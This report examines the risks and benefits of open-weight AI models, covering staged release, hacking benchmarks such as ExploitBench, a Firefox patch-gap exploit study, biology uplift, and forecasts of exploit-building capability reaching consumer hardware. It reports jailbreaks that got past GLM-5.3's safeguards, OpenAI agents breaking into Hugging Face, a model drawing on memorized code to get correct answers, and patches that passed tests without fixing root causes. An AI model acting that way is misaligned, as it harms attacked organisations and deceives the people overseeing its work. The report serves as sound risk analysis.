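A developer can keep some control for a while by releasing a model in stages. It might first offer the model only through its own service or to selected testers, then publish the weights if nothing alarming turns up. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between closed and open release, but none is close to practical for large models. Keeping part of the model on the developer's server slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Locking a model to approved hardware requires special chips. Encryption that hides a model's weights from the people running it works only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

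Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and offered it through its own services, but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. The company had trained the model to find security flaws, and wrote in the model card that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments, and that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

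OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open models with such skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. Z.ai published the weights anyway. noze dates the release to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, while the Chinese news site ifeng reports that Z.ai announced it on the evening of the 28th. By 2 September, Unsloth's quantized versions alone had been downloaded 74,544 times, and others had made versions for Macs and NVIDIA cards. The model card later listed 37 quantized versions.

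TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, after letting people try it anonymously. Its weights came out under the MIT licence, without the full model's security-review condition. It has 321 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it takes up about 174 GB and fits on a 256 GB desktop, which is too small for the full model. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

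A two-week delay is long enough to find some unexpected problems, and the developer can still cancel the release if it finds one. It also gives defenders a short head start, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install security updates. The delay doesn't prevent misuse after the release. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights, so the registration they require has no end date.

The developer also decides alone whether the tests are good enough. The US government has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of new models, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models. That seems backwards, because a review before release is the last chance to stop an open model, while a developer can still change a closed one afterwards.

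### What private running is good for

The lack of a provider also makes private models useful. In a 2024 report, the US government's NTIA named confidentiality among the main benefits of open weights, because people can use a model without sharing data with another company. This matters to hospitals, law firms and anyone else with sensitive records. Hegghammer, the academic who studies jihadist propaganda, built his machine for this reason, and a provider's classifiers might well mistake his research for extremism.

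After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, Hugging Face wanted help investigating the breach. The guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, apparently because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. According to Axios, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that advocates of open models used the incident to urge American policymakers to support open weights. The example is strong because the safeguards hindered the victim of an attack, but providers may be able to fix the problem by verifying defenders and giving them fewer restrictions.

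AISI points out that a provider also can't change or retire a model that people run themselves. A researcher can therefore repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, and a company can build a product without worrying that the model's behavior will change.

Much safety research needs the weights too. AISI's own Model Transparency team uses them, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Kadadekar and Kaya could study how quantization affects refusals only because they could download the models and quantize them. They didn't need a data centre, since all the models they tested had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

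Many of these benefits don't require owning the hardware. Someone who rents a cloud server can alter a model, keep an old version and avoid sending text to a model provider. A rule that made cloud companies verify their customers' identities, without reading what they write, would preserve most of these benefits. Customers would lose their anonymity, which matters to some dissidents and journalists, who would have the most reason to buy their own machines.

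## What the evidence says about misuse

The marginal risk of a technology is the harm people can do with it beyond what they could already do without it. A model that explains how a common poison works adds almost nothing if any library book explains it too. An attacker who doesn't have open-weight models can still turn to closed models, ordinary hacking tools and hired specialists, so those are the right comparison. Running a model at home is a further step, and its risk needs a separate comparison:

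risk added by open weights = harm possible with open models on rented machines − harm possible with closed models and other existing means

risk added by home hardware = harm possible when people can also run the models at home − harm possible when they can only rent

More efficient inference mainly affects the added risk from people being able to run models on home hardware. But most published evidence concerns open weights in general, because nearly all the testers ran the models in data centres.

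### How far open models trail at hacking

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before spring 2026. It cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Claude Mythos Preview. Building working exploits is harder, and recent models have improved most at that.

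In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the eight hardest require an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

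AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI estimates from these tests that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the network result because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

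CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, the most serious of which is running any code the attacker chooses.

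The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached that most serious milestone in 41 tasks, whereas the best models reached it in 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but it was clearly far behind the best models.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. Real networks are harder to attack than this one, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route to the end.

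In July 2026, these results suggested that open models were still a long way from building dangerous exploits by themselves, though AISI had warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its ExploitBench score, as reported by Z.ai, as 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.

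| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21 to 24% | CAISI; UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

The setups differ a little, so small gaps in score are not meaningful. But GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score and came close to Mythos Preview, a model about four and a half months older. Japan's AI Safety Institute also concluded that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on another test, CyberGym. This is less impressive because Epoch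 AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, so it can hardly distinguish between strong models.

GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, so it needs no more memory. Anyone who had bought a machine to run GLM-5.2 could download GLM-5.3 two months later and have a model with twice the exploit-building ability. Hardware is therefore a poor guide to what a private user can do, even over a few months.

### Tests of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic and Irregular

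Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Blanco (2026) reports on the blog of the hosting company Donweb that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

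Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and had released Mythos Preview with restricted access. But government testers broadly agree with Anthropic about GLM-5.3's capability. CAISI published an assessment twelve days before Anthropic's that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

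The safeguard results also fit CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. The bypass rate matters mainly for people who use the model through a host, since those who run it privately can download a version that doesn't refuse.

The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) published an automated summary of an article in The Decoder. It reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Flash fits on a 256 GB desktop at 4 bits, so if the figure is correct, the hardware needed for this kind of work costs about half as much as a machine for the full model.

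Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). On the same benchmark, Epoch AI reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, succeeded completely in 29.2% and 16.6% of runs. By that measure, GLM-5.3 would have scored 23% if every run of its three completed scenarios had succeeded, and less otherwise. It therefore probably still trailed Mythos Preview on long attacks, though it had nearly caught up at building single exploits.

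In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This doesn't work for real flaws, because the original contains them too, so tests with planted flaws probably overstate how good models are at finding new ones. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when the researchers told it not to.

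### The Firefox study

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks before the update arrived. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built a web page that read files from the computer of anyone who opened it, with no click or download. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model had only public information and simple tools, and it worked without help after one initial instruction.

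GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each (Lee 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the targets were up-to-date versions of a browser with about 200 million users.

But the six successes aren't independent. The Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU reports that every attack also relied on the same previously unknown flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on a similar attempt on Chrome, which failed. This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of $20.40, unless Anthropic started from a known flaw in an older version, as ExploitBench does.

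Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. A private machine would be much slower. At June 2026 prices for GLM-5.2, $1,000 pays for about 650 million tokens if 95% of them are input. The private server with two RTX 5090 cards needs about three and a half days to process 100 million tokens, so it would need about three weeks to process 650 million. The Firefox releases in the test were current for less than a week on average. Renting more machines therefore has an advantage over owning one when an attack must be finished before the next update.

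### What an attack costs

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all at the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model was also weaker on the network and did worse than a cheaper Claude model from seven months earlier. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

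A 512 GB Mac Studio costs as much as about 480 of the GLM-5.2 runs. At three and a half days per run, the machine would take more than four and a half years to complete that many, so few attackers would buy one to save money.

Failed attempts make little difference to this. Suppose Kimi K3 completes the simulated attack in one run out of ten, though a single success is weak evidence for that rate. Serving the model costs a data centre roughly $0.26 per million tokens, so ten runs would cost about $260 before the host's profit. In a real network, the bigger problem for the attacker would be that any of the nine failures might alert the defenders.

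For many attackers, then, home hardware provides secrecy and permanent access more than it saves money. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private inference could transform cybercrime. He describes criminals managing teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with occasional human supervision.

But rented servers already offer much of that privacy, and criminals have long rented them under false names. Saxe's argument is therefore a stronger reason to worry about open weights than about home hardware. Owning the machine matters most to people who can't risk leaving a rental record, or who expect cloud companies to cut them off.

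People who already own a gaming card are a partial exception. Their computing costs almost nothing extra, but they can run only much smaller models. None of these studies tested such a model or reported results for the full models at the precision a home user would choose. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on data-centre cards, whereas the versions that would fit on a desktop use 4 or 2 bits. Heavy quantization damages long agent tasks more than short questions, so the published scores are closer to an upper limit for home use than to an estimate of it.

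### Documented misuse

Public cases of misuse don't yet show that criminals need home hardware. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but the model behind those agents could have been closed.

Malware that calls a language model has existed since at least July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a program that asked an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for the infected computer. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a host could have noticed and blocked it. A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware that called gpt-oss-20b through software for local inference, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Malware that included this model would have to put almost 13 GiB on the victim's machine, which is hard to hide, but better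 small models would make it easier for malware to carry a model undetected.

Some of the best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models. Saxe points to two reports by Anthropic, one of them on an espionage campaign that attackers had largely automated with Claude. Anthropic could write those reports because it had records of what its users did. Nobody has such records for models run on private machines, so these cases don't show that criminals prefer closed models.

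By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, took this as a weakness in the case for banning them. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because investigators can rarely tell from an exploit which model wrote it. If they could link one serious attack in ten to a particular model, the chance that they would link none of five such attacks is 59% (0.9^5). Five or six weeks is also a short time to discover an intrusion and publish the results.

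Later that month, companies and researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities, including severe flaws in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a service for storing code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier view and described the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He also suggested that the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working, because more people were working on repairs. The disclosures don't settle anything about open models, since The Next Web reported that security researchers found the PHP flaws with models from OpenAI and Google.

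### Biology

A model's hacking ability is easy to test because an exploit either works or doesn't. Researchers can't ethically test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they rely on indirect tests.

When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, it answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether the answers were correct. Published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) often made its answers less detailed.

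GLM-5.2 does well on science questions. In CAISI's tests it scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 90.9% for Opus 4.8. On a harder set of science problems it scored 74.5%, against 83.0% for Mythos Preview. The gap between open and closed models is much smaller on these tests than on hacking tests, but the questions are general, and a high score is only weak evidence that a model could guide someone through a dangerous project.

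Researchers disagree about how much such guidance would help. Many biologists think the main obstacle is hands-on skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing why an experiment has failed, which people learn at the bench rather than from text. Others reply that a model can diagnose problems as they come up, as a tutor would. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) provides some support for this view. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of its questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

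A laboratory trial gave less support to the tutor idea. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt a series of standard laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may help more.

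The open model GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a few months after the trial ended. Someone with a private copy of GLM-5.2 therefore has help at least roughly as good as the novices in the trial had, and most of those novices still failed in the laboratory. This is mildly reassuring about the open models of mid-2026, but not about later ones.

Running models on home hardware may matter more for misuse in biology than in hacking. An attack on a network can use 100 million tokens, but a conversation about an experiment might need only a few thousand, which a slow machine could handle. Secrecy also matters more in biology, because a single alarming question could lead a hosting company to report the user. However, small models are at a disadvantage in biology because they store fewer facts, and developers can filter dangerous biology out of training data more easily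 than they can filter out hacking.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). These are the developer's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

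The evidence from closed models is better. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations in May 2026 were about 3.6 times the 2025 level. It cautions that spending on the search also rose sharply, so the model may account for only part of the increase. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

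Closed models also let a developer give defenders a head start. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, and OpenAI passed them to Mozilla with suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Z.ai's chosen partners had GLM-5.3 for about two weeks before Z.ai published the weights and made the same tool available to everyone else.

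Open models are still valuable to defenders who can't send their material to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the example of logs and vulnerability reports that have to stay on internal systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in because the closed models had refused to help. Most such organisations can afford a server, so they depend less than hobbyists do on compression and offloading. An organisation that runs its own model also has to do its own monitoring and access control.

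Finding flaws faster helps only if someone can repair them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a patch that closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers recommend having skilled engineers, who are already in short supply, supervise the work.

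Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and should put more effort into securing systems than into restricting models. The Firefox study supports the advice to secure systems, however home hardware develops. The attack worked because anyone could read the fix before users received it, and Mozilla can shorten that delay without controlling who has the weights. Hospitals and small companies that install updates months late would still be exposed, including to attackers who use rented machines.

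## Forecasting when a dangerous capability reaches consumer devices

A dangerous capability usually spreads in four stages. It appears first in one company's closed model. Some months later an open-weight model has it, but running that model takes a server or a very expensive desktop. Then developers release a model with the capability that is small enough for a gaming graphics card, and finally one small enough for a 16 GB laptop or a phone. The delay before the second stage depends on how quickly other developers catch up and whether they publish their weights. The later delays depend mainly on how small developers can make a model that has the capability.

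For building exploits, the first two stages are over. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). About four and a half months later, in the last week of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds exploits almost as well. Nobody can yet firmly date the third and fourth stages, and reasonable methods give estimates more than a year apart.

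### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 study by Epoch AI had estimated the average delay since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the rise to four months may be noise.

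GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out more than eight months apart, which seems inconsistent with a four-month lag, partly because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is "not significantly better". Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and the open model only has to beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. If an open model must have a higher score to catch up, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. Epoch AI's looser rule may also treat it as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the lag shorter. Requiring a higher score raises the average lag for 2026 from four months to six.

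The lag also depends on when it is measured, because an open model is closest to the frontier at release and then falls a day further behind every day until a better open model comes out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag only on the release dates of open models that beat all earlier ones, which gives lower figures. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older, but on CAISI's tests it matched only GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

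The choice of index can matter even more. DeepSeek V3 has the widest gap in yaroslavvb's data, where in December 2024 it only matched a closed model from almost ten months earlier. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, it scored higher than any closed model released before 12 September 2024, so it was three and a half months behind. yaroslavvb warns that the Artificial Analysis index relies on hard, recent benchmarks, so its ranking of older, low-scoring models is noisy.

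Another method measures the gap between closed and open models on each benchmark separately, without a combined index. For a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, it measures the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open model doing so. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such comparisons, it gave a gap of 4 to 6 months in 2026 on benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. By this measure, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

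The difference between public and private questions is probably the most important reason the estimates disagree. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The threshold method also has biases, some of which make the gap look too long. Benchmark makers test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to reach a score early by luck. They also often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

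All these methods measure past progress, either how long open models took to match earlier closed models or the age of the closed models that today's open models match. A forecaster wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, and some of those gaps may last longer than any on record. Closed developers also don't always release their strongest models, so the true frontier can be further ahead than public scores indicate.

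For an unfamiliar task, the figure of 8 to 10 months from private benchmarks seems the safer starting point. The ability to build exploits spread faster, probably because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work.

### When exploit-building reaches a gaming card

The simplest forecast adds a typical lag to the date when a closed model first had the capability. Models that fit on one gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to Epoch AI. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so a model that fits on one card should match it between October 2026 and April 2027.

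The data behind that lag end in August 2025, but a later score suggests the lag hasn't shrunk much. Epoch AI's 2026 data include Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on a 32 GB card at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3 and was ten months older. Ten months is towards the long end of Epoch AI's range, though the uncertainty is large (the interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151).

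A second forecast starts from the first open-weight model and asks how long developers will need to shrink it. If the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves at a steady rate, then:

months to wait = h × log₂(N ÷ M)

N is the size of the first open model with the capability, M is the largest model the device can hold, and h is the number of months per halving. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and a 32 GB card holds about 40 billion at 4 bits:

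log₂(753 ÷ 40) ≈ 4.2 halvings

4.2 × 3.5 months ≈ 15 months

Fifteen months from late August 2026 is November 2027. The rate of 3.5 months comes from a later version of the densing law, which covers 51 models and appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*. The same sum gives dates for smaller devices:

| Device | Largest model at 4 bits | Halvings needed | Forecast date |
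|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB gaming card | 40 billion | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 24 GB gaming card | 27 billion | 4.8 | January 2028 |
| 16 GB laptop | 12 billion | 6.0 | May 2028 |
| Phone | 4 billion | 7.6 | November 2028 |

An expensive laptop with much more memory belongs with the gaming cards in this table. Willison (2026), for example, runs Qwen 3.8 27B on such a laptop.

Osman, who founded a company that helps people run models locally, makes a similar forecast. He expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk, and calls this conservative. The halving formula gives a date of September 2027. But GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was less than half of GLM-5.3's, so a model that met Osman's forecast could still be far worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

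In the third forecast, *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder extends trends in the Artificial Analysis index for models of different sizes to estimate when a basic MacBook Air will run a model as good as Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Pateder assumes that open models stay about four months behind on benchmarks and that laptops don't improve. Matching Fable 5 on real work would take another 6 to 12 months after matching its benchmark scores.

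Adding 6 to 12 months to the halving formula's date for a 16 GB laptop gives November 2028 to May 2029, close to Pateder's date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two forecasts concern different abilities (the Artificial Analysis index covers far more than hacking) and both depend on small models continuing to improve at the recent rate.

The earliest of these dates, October 2026, has already passed. The published exploit scores for GLM-5.3 and its rivals don't show whether a model that runs on a gaming card has reached this level, because they come from much larger models. The smallest of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 321 billion parameters, eight times the limit for a 32 GB card. The obvious small candidates are Qwen 3.8 27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer. According to Willison, Meta promotes Muse Glimmer with results on tests of programming, research and tool use, but a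 good score on those doesn't show that a model can turn a browser flaw into an attack. Running ExploitBench on both models every few months would be the cheapest way to improve the forecast.

### Which assumptions move the date

The first two forecasts for a 32 GB card are 7 to 13 months apart, mostly because they use different halving times. Past cases suggest that 3.5 months can be far too long. EXAONE 4.0 32B outscored DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond less than six months after R1's release, with 1/21 as many parameters. That is 4.4 halvings at about 1.3 months each, whereas the densing law would have predicted 15 months for the same reduction.

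In another example from Osman, Qwen 3.6 27B beat the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which came out only two or three months earlier and has nearly 15 times as many parameters. The newer model's lead is clearest on some coding tests, and the larger one still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Both larger models in these examples are mixture-of-experts models, and both smaller ones are dense. The larger Qwen model uses 17 billion parameters per token, while the smaller one uses all 27 billion. A dense replacement can therefore need far less memory while doing more computation per token. GLM-5.3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a dense model may be able to do the same work with fewer than its 753 billion parameters. If 200 billion were enough, the wait would be 2.3 halvings, or eight months.

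Progress could also be slower than the 3.5-month figure implies. Li found that the number of facts a model of a given size knows has barely increased over time, and exploit-building may depend on detailed knowledge of particular software. The densing law is based on general exam questions, mathematics and short programming problems, none of which resembles a day-long attempt to break into a browser.

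The forecast also depends on the starting model. If GLM-5.3-Flash is about as good as the full model, only three halvings remain, but the one attack on Chrome that Le Fil IA reports is weak evidence that it is.

The table shows how each assumption changes the date for a 32 GB card.

| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| Small models trail Mythos Preview by 6 months | October 2026 |
| They shrink as fast as on GPQA Diamond (1.3 months per halving) | February 2027 |
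| They trail Mythos Preview by 12 months | April 2027 |
| A dense model of 200 billion parameters could replace GLM-5.3 | Late April 2027 |
| The 3.5-month rate, starting from GLM-5.3-Flash | July 2027 |
| The 3.5-month rate, starting from GLM-5.3 | November 2027 |
| Exploit-building shrinks half as fast (7 months per halving) | February 2029 |

Five of the seven dates fall before August 2027, so 2027 looks like the best single guess. But the rows aren't independent, and the date in the last row is no less plausible just because it is an outlier.

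Hardware has a smaller effect than the halving rate. Doubling a card's memory brings the date forward by about one halving, or 3.5 months. Storing the weights at 2 bits instead of 4 has a similar effect, because a 32 GB card can then hold about 90 billion parameters. This brings the date forward from November 2027 to July 2027, but only if the model still works properly at 2 bits, and small models mostly don't on agent tasks.

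A gaming PC can also run larger models than its graphics card can hold. Yuchen Jin reports, in a post that ℏεsam (2026) shared, that a PC with an RTX 5090 runs the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 24 tokens per second. At 4 bits that model takes up about 153 GB, so most of it must be in ordinary memory. GLM-5.3-Flash is 13% larger and should fit on a similar PC with 192 GB of memory. For the few people who own such a machine, the third stage may therefore have arrived in autumn 2026. Jin predicts that gaming PCs will run models as capable as Fable 5 at a decent speed by the end of 2027.

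### What breaks these forecasts

A small model tuned on security tasks could appear to reach the Mythos level months before it is any use against unfamiliar software. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on such tasks and then reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That score beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios. A forecaster who used only CyberGym would have concluded that open models no longer trailed closed ones at hacking, but ExploitBench still showed a gap.

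The lag in months between closed and open models is a poor guide to capabilities that arrive suddenly. In the summer of 2024, the open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Epoch AI's index. Extrapolating from that would have missed the gap that reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

Open models can also improve suddenly. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score through fine-tuning alone, and a 27-billion-parameter model could make a similar gain without any advance in compression.

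**Release policy.** The lag measures how long developers take to catch up and publish, but past data can't show whether they will keep publishing. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. The company might publish the weights with little interference, give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or work with the government to keep the model secret. Three of the four writers gave free release probabilities of 20%, 35% and 45%. The fourth thought secrecy was the most likely outcome.

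Within about six weeks, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights after a self-imposed two-week delay. Selected security partners got early access, but this was still much closer to free release than to either alternative. ChinaTalk had also imagined a model of well over a trillion parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 is small enough to run on a single desktop.

One release doesn't guarantee that others will follow. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and notes that some Chinese developers have begun to keep models closed to make money. If the main Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a four-month lag could grow to years without any change in their technical ability. The halving formula would also fail, because it assumes that somebody will train the smaller model and give it away.

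A device may have enough memory to hold a capable model but be too slow to use it for a long task. Suppose an attack like those on Firefox takes 650 million tokens, 5% of them output. A gaming PC that generates 50 tokens per second would need seven and a half days to generate the output alone. A small model with the necessary skill might therefore finish after Mozilla had shipped the fix, though the attack could still work against people who hadn't installed it.

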